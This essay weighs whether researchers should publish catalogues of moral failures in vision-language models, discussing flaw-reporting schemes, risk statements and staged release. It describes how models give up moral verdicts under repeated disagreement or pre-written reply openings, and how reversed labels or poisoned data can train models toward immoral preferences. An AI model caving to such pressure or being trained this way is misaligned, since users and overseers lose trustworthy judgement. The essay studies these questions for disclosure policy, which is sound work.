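AI has also begun to change the older dispute. In *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), Schneier reports Melissa Hathaway's argument that AI models can now find exploitable software flaws on their own at unprecedented speed and scale. That supports his view that attackers don't need researchers to tell them about flaws. But his case also depends on flaws being repaired, and faster discovery makes it harder for repairs to keep up.

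### Where the analogy fails

A programmer can usually trace a software bug to particular lines of code and change them. A model's moral weakness is instead a statistical tendency shaped by training data, so it can be hard to identify precisely even when it is easy to exploit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the same of flaws in machine learning generally.

One example is therefore weak evidence. Cattell and colleagues point out that everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use. The same goes for one bad moral verdict. If a model flips its verdict in 3 of 10 randomly chosen cases, the 95% confidence interval for its true flip rate runs from about 11% to 60%. With 300 flips in 1,000 cases, the interval runs from about 27% to 33%.

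This difference strengthens the case for publishing data. A single demonstration can prove that a program has a bug, but other people can check a flip rate only if they have the test cases used to measure it. They also need to know how the researchers chose those cases, since a biased selection can make a sound model look bad. Public test cases make that abuse harder, along with the opposite one that also worries Cattell and colleagues, in which a maker rejects a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can verify.

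The argument that publicity forces repairs is weaker for models than for ordinary software. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the damage. A model has no faulty line of code to remove. Its maker may have to retrain it, change its architecture or redefine its purpose, so even a company under pressure may be unable to release a fix within days. The problem can also return in a later version, so Cattell and colleagues want makers to keep the examples from each accepted report and test new versions against them. If test sets are public, outsiders can also test new versions.

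The definition of a flaw is also less clear. The CVE definition covers damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and a wrong moral verdict doesn't fit easily into any of these. Cattell and colleagues propose a wider category that includes unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope the maker has set out for the model. Under that definition, moral sycophancy is a flaw only if the maker has said or implied that the model should hold to its judgements, so fewer behaviours count as flaws when a maker promises little.

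### A reporting system for AI flaws

In March 2025, Longpre and Appel's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* presented a proposal by 34 authors to adapt the security tradition of reporting flaws to general-purpose AI. The group worried that many researchers either don't report the flaws they find or tell only one developer, even though similar systems often share a flaw.

The proposal asks researchers to follow a maker's rules for testing and to file standardised reports. Each report identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy the flaw violates. For flaws in a model's output, the report should also state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output, which deals with part of the statistical problem.

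Under the proposal, makers should promise not to sue researchers who keep to the rules, accept anonymous reports, publish a disclosure policy and pay "flaw bounties" that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. A new coordination centre would pass each report to every affected company and decide how long to wait before telling the public. The proposal is a form of coordinated disclosure that favours publishing the details eventually, but not always at once.

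AI companies have only partly adopted protections for outside research and channels for reporting vulnerabilities. Stanford HAI describes an earlier review that found that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection for outside research. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025), Piao, Li and Woods found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks.

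In January, HackerOne (2026), a bug bounty company some of whose staff contributed to the proposal, launched a safe harbour for AI research. Firms that join promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers and to support them if third parties do. Joining is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside testing. Under its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing with the company.

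In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It requires attacks that hijack a user's AI agent to be reproducible at least 50% of the time, so OpenAI accepts statistical thresholds in principle. But the bounty excludes general breaches of content policy that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A tendency to give up moral verdicts under pressure would probably not qualify, because retraining a model is hardly a discrete step. OpenAI runs a separate bounty for biological risks, whose participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

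In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues presented FLARE-AI, the most direct successor to the 2025 proposal. Of the 12 existing reporting systems they compared, only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. FLARE-AI has six required fields and can send one report to several developers, databases and security agencies. Some of these organisations, including the CERT centre at Carnegie Mellon University, have committed to connecting with it.

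Longpre and colleagues nevertheless write that flaw reporting for AI "is not working at present". Barton-Cooper and Gleave similarly concluded in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* (August 2026) that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, so a research group could use it to send a table of moral flip rates to all the affected makers before publishing. But nobody has yet shown that such reports reach the right people faster or lead to more fixes.

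## The claim that the methods cannot be turned to harm

Several papers on the moral failures of VLMs include a short statement about risk. Authors can make three different claims in such a statement, and they sometimes run them together:

- Impossibility: nobody can turn the method to harm.
- Redundancy: the method gives misusers nothing they don't already have.
- Balance: people may misuse the method, but the benefits are greater.

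Let H₁ be the harm that misusers do with a method after researchers publish it, H₀ the harm they would have done with it anyway, and B the benefit of publishing. Publishing does more good than harm if

B > H₁ − H₀.

If misuse is impossible, H₁ and H₀ are both zero. If the method is redundant, H₁ equals H₀, although both may be large. Under the balance claim, H₁ can exceed H₀ as long as B is larger than the difference. Suppose misusers would use a method 98 times without the paper and 100 times with it. The redundancy claim would then be nearly true, even though the impossibility claim would be false.

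The claim that the methods cannot be turned to harm is the only one that could end the debate through facts about the methods alone. The claim that publication tells misusers nothing new would also leave no added harm to weigh if it held for every misuser, but what misusers already know varies from person to person and changes over time.

The claim that the methods cannot be used for harm is very hard to defend for a paper on perturbations. The researchers' results show that the method changes verdicts, and a model cannot distinguish a researcher's input from an identical one submitted by a misuser. The claim could hold only if readers could not reproduce the method or if a changed verdict were of no use to anyone.

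### A risk statement, step by step

In an appendix to their preprint of January 2026, Liu and colleagues explain how they tried to limit the risk of their study of five perturbations. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People could misuse the failures to influence or manipulate deployed models.
2. To reduce this risk, the study uses only simple, model-agnostic perturbations that reflect realistic interactions.
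3. These perturbations "do not introduce new exploit techniques or actionable attack recipes".
4. The authors intend to make existing weaknesses more visible and to support better tests and defences.
5. They expect the results to help practitioners judge the risks of deployment.

They don't state their conclusion, but it is presumably that publishing the study adds little risk. They begin by admitting that misuse is possible, so they are not making the impossibility claim about the study as a whole. The absence of new techniques supports the redundancy claim, and the expected help to practitioners supports the balance claim. The denial that the paper contains "actionable attack recipes" comes closest to the impossibility claim, since a reader with nothing to act on could not misuse the paper.

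People are more likely to have already thought of a simple method, but simplicity has little bearing on how useful a method is. The two perturbations that reuse the same wording in every case, the pre-written opening and repeated disagreement, changed the most verdicts. Invented backgrounds changed fewer, although they take more work because a second model must write a new one for each case. Symbols are also simple and changed the fewest, so simplicity did not predict success in either direction. Still, the two most effective methods are among the easiest for a misuser to use.

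A model-agnostic method does not have to be adapted to a particular model, so it can be used more widely. In Liu and colleagues' tables, at least one of the two methods with reusable wording had a flip rate above 50% on 20 of the 23 models. Such a method would be useful to a misuser who did not know which model a service was running. Generality also helps designers, because every maker can run the same test, so it raises both the benefit and the risk of publication.

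The restriction to simple methods did keep trained visual noise out of the paper. Liu and colleagues mention that they could have trained such noise to deceive a particular model's image encoder, which takes substantial resources and manual tuning. Publishing it would have given readers something that many of them could not make themselves. In the main text, however, the researchers say they chose simple methods because they wanted efficient ones that would work across many models, and because they aimed to diagnose weaknesses rather than achieve the highest possible success rate. Those are good reasons when testing 23 models, but a misuser would also look for efficient methods that work across many models.

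The description "realistic" fits some of the perturbations better than others. Users often disagree with chatbots, but they can rarely write the beginning of a chatbot's reply, because that usually requires control over the software around the model. Anyone running an open-weight copy has that control. The realism of user disagreement also creates a difficulty for defenders, because a filter cannot easily tell a misuser's objection from an honest one.

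Liu and colleagues have good grounds for saying that their techniques are not new, and they cite earlier research on persuasion, pre-written openings and sycophancy. They do claim that their study is the first to make the stability of moral judgement its central measure. Their flip rates by model, topic and kind of pressure are new.

### The statement and its own appendix

The weakest step is the denial that the paper contains actionable recipes. In their reproducibility appendix, Liu and colleagues offer "detailed instructions for implementing the five categories of moral perturbations". They print the exact wording for the three textual perturbations, and the two visual ones need only a brief description. They also promise to release their perturbation scripts under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them for any purpose.

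The paper's vocabulary elsewhere also conflicts with its risk statement. It illustrates each perturbation with two "successful attack examples" and scores defences by an "attack mitigation rate". The security company Promptfoo lists the paper's methods in its public vulnerability database (*VLM Moral Persuasion*, 2026), but has not rated their severity and records no independent reproduction.

By "attack recipes", the researchers may mean only instructions for making a deployed system do serious damage. The sentence would then be defensible, because their methods only change which of two letters a model prints. But this defence assumes that a changed verdict is of little use, and they offer no evidence for that. It also fits poorly with their opening admission that people could use these failures to manipulate deployed models.

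The authors' good intentions do not show that the methods cannot be turned to harm, because anyone with the wording and an open-weight model can repeat the experiment for another purpose.

The final version, published by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), has the same abstract as the preprint. At 20 pages, it is too long to contain only the main text and references, so it probably includes at least some of the appendices. The ACL's page for the paper links to the text and a checklist but lists no code, though Liu and colleagues may have released the scripts elsewhere.

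### The reply that the wording is obvious

Liu and colleagues could answer that the wording is obvious, since people were telling chatbots that they were wrong long before researchers measured the effect. Printing the sentence would then add almost nothing to the risk, and withholding it would make the study harder to check.

This is their best reply, and it is a strong one for repeated disagreement. But if everyone already knows the wording, everyone can already misuse it. The reply therefore supports the claim that publishing the methods adds nothing new, and counts against the claim that they cannot be turned to harm. It is also weaker for the pre-written opening, which many casual users have probably never heard of.

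Even when an idea is obvious, some ways of phrasing it can be more effective than others. In the experiments by Rabby and colleagues, firmly telling the model it was wrong changed far more verdicts than merely suggesting another view. The exact wording therefore carries some information that the general idea does not.

Supporters of full publication want the exact wording in print because small differences can change the results, so they cannot easily also claim that the wording is worthless to a misuser. They can answer that a researcher needs the same words to compare percentages, while a misuser needs only some words that work and can often try several in a few minutes. This answer is weaker when the misuser gets only one attempt, such as when submitting a picture to an automated moderator that blocks accounts after a violation.

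### The strongest version of the claim

Lin and colleagues go further in the version of their paper published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They write in their impact statement that the work "poses no foreseeable societal or deployment risks". This is still weaker than claiming that harm is impossible, because a risk can exist without being foreseeable. They also end the statement by calling the expected impact "low-risk", not risk-free. They do not say that their method cannot be repurposed for malicious ends, and neither do Liu and colleagues or Yang and colleagues about theirs.

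| Work | Do the authors admit possible misuse? | Main reason given | Nearest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, ICML version | no | public, verified data without private information | impossibility |
| Liu and colleagues | yes | simple, general methods that are not new | redundancy |
| Yang and colleagues | yes | value to safety research | balance |
| Rabby and colleagues | no risk statement | none | none |

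The word "foreseeable" is hard to defend because many of the same people had already foreseen a risk. Ten of the twelve people who wrote the perturbation study also co-wrote the ICML paper. In that study, public since January 2026, they used these same photographs to demonstrate failures that they said people could misuse. In defence of Lin and colleagues, that risk comes mainly from the perturbations, and their own data set contains none.

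The preprint by Rabby and colleagues has a section on limitations but no statement of risk. A limitations section covers how the results might be wrong or incomplete, while a risk statement covers what people might do with them if they are right. A more reliable way of changing verdicts has fewer limitations but is more useful to a misuser.

### Four arguments that a method is harmless

Lin and colleagues support their conclusion by pointing out that their data come from public sources and contain no sensitive or private information. This mainly addresses privacy and does little to address misuse, because the researchers selected the photographs, labeled them and added test results. In their tables, proprietary models judged 96% of integrity cases correctly but only 80% of sanctity cases, which nobody could have learned from the original pictures on Pinterest or Reddit.

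Authors can also argue that their method only measures a model. Lin and colleagues call their work an evaluation benchmark, and Liu and colleagues say their aim is diagnosis. This argument is stronger for Lin and colleagues, who show the model an unaltered case and record its answer. The tests by Liu and colleagues and by Rabby and colleagues measure stability by trying to make a model give up its verdict, which a misuser would also do, for a different reason. Yang and colleagues also call their tool diagnostic, but they accept that people could use any evaluation tool to exploit weaknesses.

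The argument that these methods produce only verdicts is more promising because it bears directly on how serious misuse would be. A model that wrongly approves of theft has not explained how to steal. In these experiments, it has usually printed only a single letter or a short answer. A misuser who wants practical help needs more than that, and the flip rates do not show that a model that changes its verdict will also provide that help.

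A verdict can still matter by itself, most obviously when an automated moderator acts on it. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warns that a model that endorses unethical behaviour may also motivate a user to do something harmful that they would not otherwise have done. According to the paper, this is most likely when the user trusts the model as a personal assistant or sees it as an authority. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not estimate how often it happens. It considers the effect especially harmful when the user had no bad intentions at the start, a case that authors will miss if they think only about deliberate misuse.

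Authors could instead try to prevent misuse through a licence. Liu and colleagues cannot argue that theirs does this, because Apache 2.0 lets people use their scripts for any purpose. They describe the photographic data set from Lin and colleagues as released "for research purposes" under the same licence, but that licence does not limit use to research. A stricter licence might deter a company that feared a lawsuit, but it would do much less to deter an anonymous person running a downloaded model at home.

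### What conferences ask authors to write

Conference rules help explain the form of these statements. The ACL requires authors to fill in a checklist on responsible research, stating whether they discussed potential risks and, if so, where. The checklist also covers credit, licences, the intended use of data and models, private or offensive content, dataset statistics, computing resources and the use of AI assistants. Liu and colleagues address these topics in almost the same order in the appendix that contains their risk statement.

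Authors can truthfully answer the question about risk by pointing to a single paragraph. They do not have to show that the paragraph is correct, estimate what a misuser would gain or say which part of the release creates the risk. The ACL also asks them to describe their experiments in enough detail for others to understand and repeat them. Liu and colleagues may therefore have written the reproducibility appendix to meet one requirement and the risk statement to meet the other without comparing the two, which would explain the contradiction without bad faith.

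ICML asks for a statement of a paper's potential broader impact, including its ethical aspects and future consequences for society. For papers whose implications are already well established in machine learning, ICML provides a ready-made sentence saying that no particular consequence needs highlighting. Authors can therefore meet the requirement without examining any specific risk.

The requirement does seem to affect whether authors write a statement at all. The May 2025 preprint by Lin and colleagues goes straight from the conclusion to the references, while the ICML version has an impact statement in between. Apart from an opening description of the benchmark, the statement is three sentences long, and most of it concerns the quality of the data and the expected benefits. It contains no analysis of how someone might misuse the work.

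More specific questions might produce better answers. The paper by Park and colleagues includes checklist guidelines that match those of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Under these guidelines, authors should point out any "direct path" from their work to a harmful application. A better image generator has a direct path to deepfakes, for example, so a paper presenting one may need to mention them. But a paper on a general algorithm for training neural networks need not point out that someone could use it to train a deepfake generator faster.

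By that standard, Liu and colleagues would have to report a direct path to harm, because their perturbations can make a model approve of something wrong, as a misuser may want. The path from the photographs that Lin and colleagues collected is longer, because a misuser would first have to work out how to exploit the weak topics or train a model on reversed labels.

Under the same guidelines, authors should consider harm from mistakes during intended use as well as from misuse. Lin and colleagues claim that their benchmark poses no foreseeable deployment risks, but a firm could use it exactly as they intended and conclude that an accurate model is safe to deploy. Gemma 3 27B was the most accurate of the 19 models Lin and colleagues tested, at 89.6%, but in the study by Liu and colleagues its flip rate under repeated disagreement was 89.9%.

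## The case for withholding or staging the details

A paper can report that a model's moral judgement fails without publishing everything a reader would need to make it fail. Supporters of withholding or staging the details accept that the main findings should be public, but they want researchers to justify publishing each further level of detail, from the exact wording to the program that makes new cases.

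The argument for withholding or staging the details starts from the idea of an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Careful research doesn't remove this risk, because an accurate catalogue of a model's failures is more useful to a misuser than a sloppy one.

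### How accurate information can help a misuser

There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary has to search for the ones that work. A publication that points out especially effective methods creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, even if those methods were already public. This weakens the claim that publishing a known method adds no risk, because more people may use it once a paper has drawn attention to it. Bostrom adds that defenders' conclusions become more useful to an adversary as the defenders get better at identifying their own greatest weaknesses.

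A table of flip rates by topic and model can save a misuser some of that search. Liu and colleagues found that an invented background flipped the verdicts of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open-weight model, on 12.0% of harm cases and 56.7% of reciprocity cases. Someone who tries cases at random needs an average of one divided by the flip rate to find a case that flips, which is about eight attempts for harm and fewer than two for reciprocity.

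Knowing which model to choose can help a misuser even more than knowing which topic to choose. Under repeated disagreement, average flip rates range only from 51.8% to 63.1% across topics, but from 13.8% to 96.2% across models.

Many misusers can't make these choices, however. Someone trying to get a picture past an automated moderator faces whatever model the platform uses, and someone with a violent picture can't swap it for one about an unreturned favour. Verdicts on harm were also the most stable, so the weaknesses a misuser could find in the table mostly involve milder wrongs.

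Publications can also supply a method. Bostrom distinguishes idea hazards, where a capable reader can work out the rest from a general idea, from data hazards, where the specifics are dangerous, as with a blueprint. The finding that models give in to disagreement is an idea, while the exact message that Rabby and colleagues sent is data. Removing the message from the paper would leave the idea, so it would stop only people who could not find effective wording themselves. The best candidate for removal is probably the instruction that Liu and colleagues gave a second model for inventing backgrounds, since it saves a misuser from writing a new excuse for every case.

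### Reversing a measure of good judgement

Labelled test sets carry a different risk, because someone can easily reverse the labels. Suppose a training program gives a model a reward R of +1 when its verdict matches the human label and −1 when it doesn't. Replacing R with −R rewards the model for every verdict that people consider wrong. With two options, a model that scores 95% on the original labels scores 5% on the reversed ones. On a five-point scale of acceptability, replacing each rating s with 6 − s has the same effect. Labels that capture human judgement more accurately also give misusers a more precise definition of bad judgement.

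This argument applies to test sets with human labels, such as those from Lin et al. and Yan et al. It doesn't apply directly to the dilemmas from Yang et al., which have no human labels to reverse, or to a table of flip rates.

The best-known precedent comes from drug discovery. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins, reproduces the opening of a 2022 paper he wrote with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi. Ekins runs a company whose software designs candidate medicines and normally penalises those it predicts to be toxic. A Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons invited the company to speak about misuse. The company's researchers, who say they had never considered the subject, changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity. In under six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that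 met their threshold, some of them known chemical weapons.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* therefore treats the experiment as evidence that such a system is easy to redirect, not that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the paper a "wake-up call" for the industry. In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022) thought the fear unreasonable, partly because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons. His objection concerns what a misuser would gain and doesn't dispute how easily the system can be redirected.

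How the researchers published their result is also a precedent. They withheld details of the method from print but let the reviewers see them. According to Ekins, the Swiss institute approved the paper before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut more than the researchers had. The paper still attracted coverage from *The Economist*, the *Washington Post* and many other outlets, and a telephone call from the FBI. This publicity increased the attention hazard, even though the cuts had reduced the data hazard. Ekins credits the paper with getting more people to think about dual use, but still asks whether it should have been published at all.

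A drug-design program proposed molecules that its makers had not thought of, whereas most people can tell without a moral data set that bullying is wrong. Someone who reverses the labels in such a data set mainly saves the work of collecting and labelling thousands of cases.

### Experiments with reversed preferences

The closest evidence on moral data comes from *Histoires Morales* (Leteno, Proskurina and colleagues, 2025). They translated 12,000 short English stories into French, each with one action that follows a moral norm and one that breaks it. They then trained Mistral 7B, an open-weight language model, on pairs of these actions, once to prefer the moral action and once to prefer the immoral one.

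The researchers trained the model on 8, 84, 840 or 8,400 examples and tested it on 3,500 other stories. They also checked that the training had not damaged its performance on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. They saw an effect with 84 examples, and with 840 the model almost always favoured the kind of action they had trained it towards. The test sets of Lin and colleagues and of Yan and colleagues each contain more than twice that many examples.

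The result is less alarming than it first appears because of how the researchers measured preference. They compared the model's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, for the two actions and counted the one with lower perplexity as preferred. Before any such training, a version of Mistral tuned to follow instructions favoured the moral action in only 46% of English stories and 49% of French ones, which is close to chance. Leteno and colleagues report comparable results for the base version, which they trained. The training therefore created a preference for immoral actions in a model that previously had almost no preference either way.

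When given the norm and asked outright to choose between the actions, the instruction-tuned version picked the moral one in 94% of English stories and 84% of French ones. Perplexity can't show whether reversed training would overturn those explicit choices, which are closer than perplexity to the verdicts in a moral judgement task.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a study of reward models, provides evidence that training can overturn an existing preference. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, so a fault in it can spread to the models it helps to train. Training one on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from a single domain reversed its preferences in seven other domains. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model the reward model was built from.

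The paper traces the reversal to two changes inside the reward model. Any narrow training on preferences brought the model's internal representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, but only training on harmful data then moved the harmful answers to the side that receives positive scores. To exploit this, a misuser would still have to get the altered reward model into someone's training process.

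Reversing a few labels in a large data set would probably have much less effect. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) trained GPT-4o on different mixes of correct and incorrect answers about code, finance, health and law. When 10% to 25% of the answers were wrong, the effect on the model's moral alignment was insignificant. Wrong answers about code had no effect, and those in the other fields had noticeable effects only when more than 75% of the answers were wrong. The paper also states that at least half the data must be correct before alignment reliably recovers, which is hard to reconcile with the 75% figure. Either threshold suggests that the danger comes from reversing most of a data set, which a developer can detect by checking a small sample.

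Withholding moral data sets would not prevent this kind of training, because other data can have similar effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on machine-written bad advice about ordinary subjects such as car maintenance. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) gave misaligned models a standard questionnaire on moral foundations and found that their answers tended towards the opposite pole from the original models' answers. The shift was clear in models misaligned with trivia data but weaker and less consistent in those misaligned with code.

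Some of the damage is also easy to undo. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. That helps a developer who used bad data by mistake, but a misuser with a private copy of the model has no reason to repair it.

All of these experiments used text. They make it likely that someone could train a VLM on reversed labels from a visual moral data set, but they don't show how much its judgement would change on pictures outside that set.

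### The staged release of GPT-2

Supporters of staging can cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in steps during 2019 because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text in bulk. The company first released a version with 124 million parameters, then versions with 355 million and 774 million, and finally the full model with about 1.5 billion. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the purpose was to allow time between releases to analyse the risks and benefits.

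OpenAI also shared GPT-2 with selected partners and said that their findings, or signs of misuse, could change its plans. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the largest. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more willing to release the largest version. Another partner, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible.

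When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, about nine months after the first version, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It also acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat and that determined people could build similar models themselves. Other developers had already released larger models. The lack of visible misuse may mean that staging worked or that the original fear was exaggerated. The example does show that people can use a delay to collect useful evidence.

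A catalogue would be staged by level of detail instead of model size. Researchers could first publish the overall scores and the breakdown, watch for misuse and see whether makers respond, and then decide whether to publish the wording and the data. Misuse might be hard to observe, though, because a misuser's disagreement with a model looks like anyone else's.

### Measures short of secrecy

Between silence and full release, researchers have at least five options.

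| Measure | What it keeps from misusers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to makers before publication | the results, while makers prepare a response | users and deploying firms also have to wait |
| Omission of exact wording | phrases that have been shown to work | nobody outside can repeat the test exactly |
| Access on request | cases, labels and programs, unless an approved reader leaks them | people without contacts or credentials may be excluded |
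| Results without model names | which model to choose | firms can't compare models, and makers feel less pressure |
| Delayed release | wording or data, for a limited time | checks come late and may concern outdated models |

Notice before publication follows the practice of coordinated disclosure in computer security, and it protects users best when the model is proprietary.

Leaving out model names would remove the most useful clue for a misuser who can choose a model, but also the figures a firm needs to choose a safer one. The protection may not last either, because anyone could run part of the test on the likely open-weight models and match the results to the anonymous rows if the tables were as detailed as those of Liu and colleagues.

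Access on request is related to "structured access", which *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) mentions as a possible norm for deploying powerful AI systems. For a moral test set, researchers could keep the labels on a server that accepts a model's answers and returns only a score. This would let a firm test its model without giving anyone labels to reverse. The server would need to limit submissions, because a user who changed one answer at a time could work out each label from the change in the score. But a firm that wanted to train its model on the cases would still need the data.

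Groups that build moral data sets have mostly chosen open release, even when they recognise the danger. Yang and colleagues released MDS openly. Leteno and colleagues also put their data and code online, but warn in their paper that the immoral actions could help adversaries develop malicious agents. They advise developers to check training data for such examples and remove them, which protects careful developers from accidents but does not stop deliberate misuse.

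Openness is already a matter of degree. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) notes that the usual way of publishing is often not the most open, since researchers choose which results to publicise and to whom. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, found less support for requiring people to share code, training data and trained models than other parts of their work, although others need these to replicate a result. Respondents who knew more about AI safety, or gave it higher priority, were more likely to favour reviewing the ethical implications of work before publication.

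Such a review could also come earlier. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* discusses weighing risks and benefits early in the research, and Ekins advises researchers to ask whether they should do the work before they start. For moral catalogues, an early review would be most useful when the plan includes a program that generates new ways of changing verdicts, because researchers could still design the study without that program.

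### Costs of gates, redaction and delay

Someone has to decide who gets access, and that person may prefer familiar names. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that staged or closed publication can become gatekeeping. Parties with a stake in a model could use "responsible release" as a pretext to suppress findings about its risks. Exaggerated claims of harm could also keep marginalised researchers' work from being published.

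This objection is especially strong for moral judgement. Yang and colleagues report that images amplified demographic bias in the models' decisions. People disadvantaged by this bias have a strong interest in seeing the evidence, but a model's maker has an obvious motive to call it too dangerous to publish. Although Bostrom named the hazards, he notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests. He considers bringing in outsiders as one remedy, since scholars tend to favour their own field. An independent panel with published criteria would be fairer than letting the researchers or the maker decide who gets access, but small research groups may not be able to afford one.

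Redaction makes errors harder to find. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises a case study of GPT-2 by Newman, who thought staging could prevent some harm but would also make it harder for independent researchers to evaluate the model. The conflicting results for InternVL3.5-38B under disagreement show that a catalogue has the same problem. The wording of the two tests is one of the few clues to why their results differ, and readers have it only because both groups printed it. Showing the full details to reviewers, as the drug-discovery researchers did, allows some checking before publication but doesn't help a reader who discovers a discrepancy a year later.

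Secrecy can also attract unwanted interest. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices that an idea is being concealed may infer that it is valuable. A paper that blacks out a sentence may provoke more curiosity than one that describes the method in general terms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute fears that restrictions will drive people to recreate systems underground, without proper controls. Bostrom also warns that easy exceptions to truthful reporting can weaken the norm, and he thinks that in many cases "the best response is no response".

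The case for notice and delay is weakest for open-weight models, because the maker cannot repair copies already in use. The firms running those copies could respond to a warning by switching models or having a person review difficult cases. But a researcher has no list of these firms, so the practical way to warn them is to publish. Telling only the maker would leave them exposed to anyone who had found the weakness independently.

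## Whether a catalogue gives misusers anything new

Supporters of full and staged publication both rely on assumptions about what misusers could do without the paper. A paper's counterfactual gain is what it adds to what its readers could already do or easily find out. If that gain is close to zero for misusers, withholding a catalogue protects hardly anyone and still deprives designers of information.

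### What attackers and defenders gain

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, compare what a publication does for attackers with what it does for defenders. The balance depends mainly on three things:

- Counterfactual possession: whether readers would have had the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it elsewhere.
- Absorption and application capacity: whether readers can understand the knowledge and put it to use.
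- Availability and spread of fixes: whether an adequate defence exists, and whether it reaches the systems at risk.

Publication mainly helps attackers with moderate skill, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". People with too little skill can't use the knowledge, and highly skilled people would probably have found it themselves.

A catalogue of moral failures seems to give misusers little that is new. Anyone can tell a chatbot that it is wrong without reading a paper first. People who can write the opening of a model's answer in advance often run their own open-weight copy, which they could also retrain, so the paper only gives them a quicker way to do something they could already do.

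A catalogue is more likely to teach misusers something new when it describes invented backgrounds and symbols. An ordinary user who wants to get a picture past an automated moderator can edit the picture or its caption, but might not think of using either method. In the study by Liu and colleagues, both methods changed fewer verdicts than repeated disagreement did, but a user can't argue with a moderator that issues a verdict without holding a conversation.

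The argument that misusers already know what a catalogue contains also weakens the case for publishing it, because designers would gain nothing from common knowledge either. Large model makers can test for sycophancy themselves, so they learn little from being told that disagreement changes a model's verdicts. The measured rates are more useful, because a designer has to know where failures are common, while a misuser needs only one method that works on one case. Firms that deploy someone else's model may gain the most, since few of them would run five tests on 23 models.

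Shevlane and Dafoe reject one form of the argument, that researchers may publish something because somebody else would have published it anyway. For example, Liu and colleagues and Rabby and colleagues released preprints in January and February 2026 that both tested disagreement on photographs from the same set. If each group could excuse itself by pointing to the other, neither would be responsible for a risk that they created together.

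The framework also covers harm caused by a defect in the technology itself. A model that gives in to an honest but mistaken user has such a defect, which can cause harm without anyone attacking the model. In that case, publishing the failure can only help, by prompting a repair or leading a firm to choose another model.

### How much repair would offset the gain

A simple model shows how much depends on what misusers could already do. Let p₀ be the probability that an attempt at misuse succeeds without the catalogue, and p₁ the probability with it. Suppose that publication leads makers to repair a share r of systems, and that without publication they repair none. If misusers make N attempts and every success does the same harm h, the expected harm is N × h × p₀ without publication and N × h × (1 − r) × p₁ with it. Publication lowers harm if

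(1 − r) × p₁ < p₀, which means r > 1 − p₀/p₁.

The numbers in these examples are invented. If 80% of attempts would succeed without the catalogue and 90% with it, the threshold is 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11%, so makers would have to repair only one system in nine. If 10% would succeed without the catalogue and 90% with it, the threshold is about 89%.

The model assumes that misusers make the same number of attempts either way, that nobody can fool a repaired system, and that misusers can't switch to an unrepaired one. The only benefit of publication it includes is a reduction in misuse. Changing a single assumption can shift the threshold substantially.

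| Assumption changed | Share to repair if p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.9 | Share to repair if p₀ = 0.1 and p₁ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 89% |
| Makers would repair 20% of systems without publication | 29% | 91% |
| A repair only halves the success rate | 22% | no share is enough |
| Publication doubles the number of attempts | 56% | 94% |

When the number of attempts doubles, the lower threshold rises from 11% to 56%, although each attempt is hardly more likely to succeed. For a well-known method, the attention a paper attracts could therefore do more harm than the information in it.

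The case for publication is weaker still if misusers can choose which system to use. Repairing 90% of systems may achieve little if all the misusers can move to the remaining 10%. For copies of open-weight models that nobody repairs, r is zero, so any rise from p₀ to p₁ adds harm.

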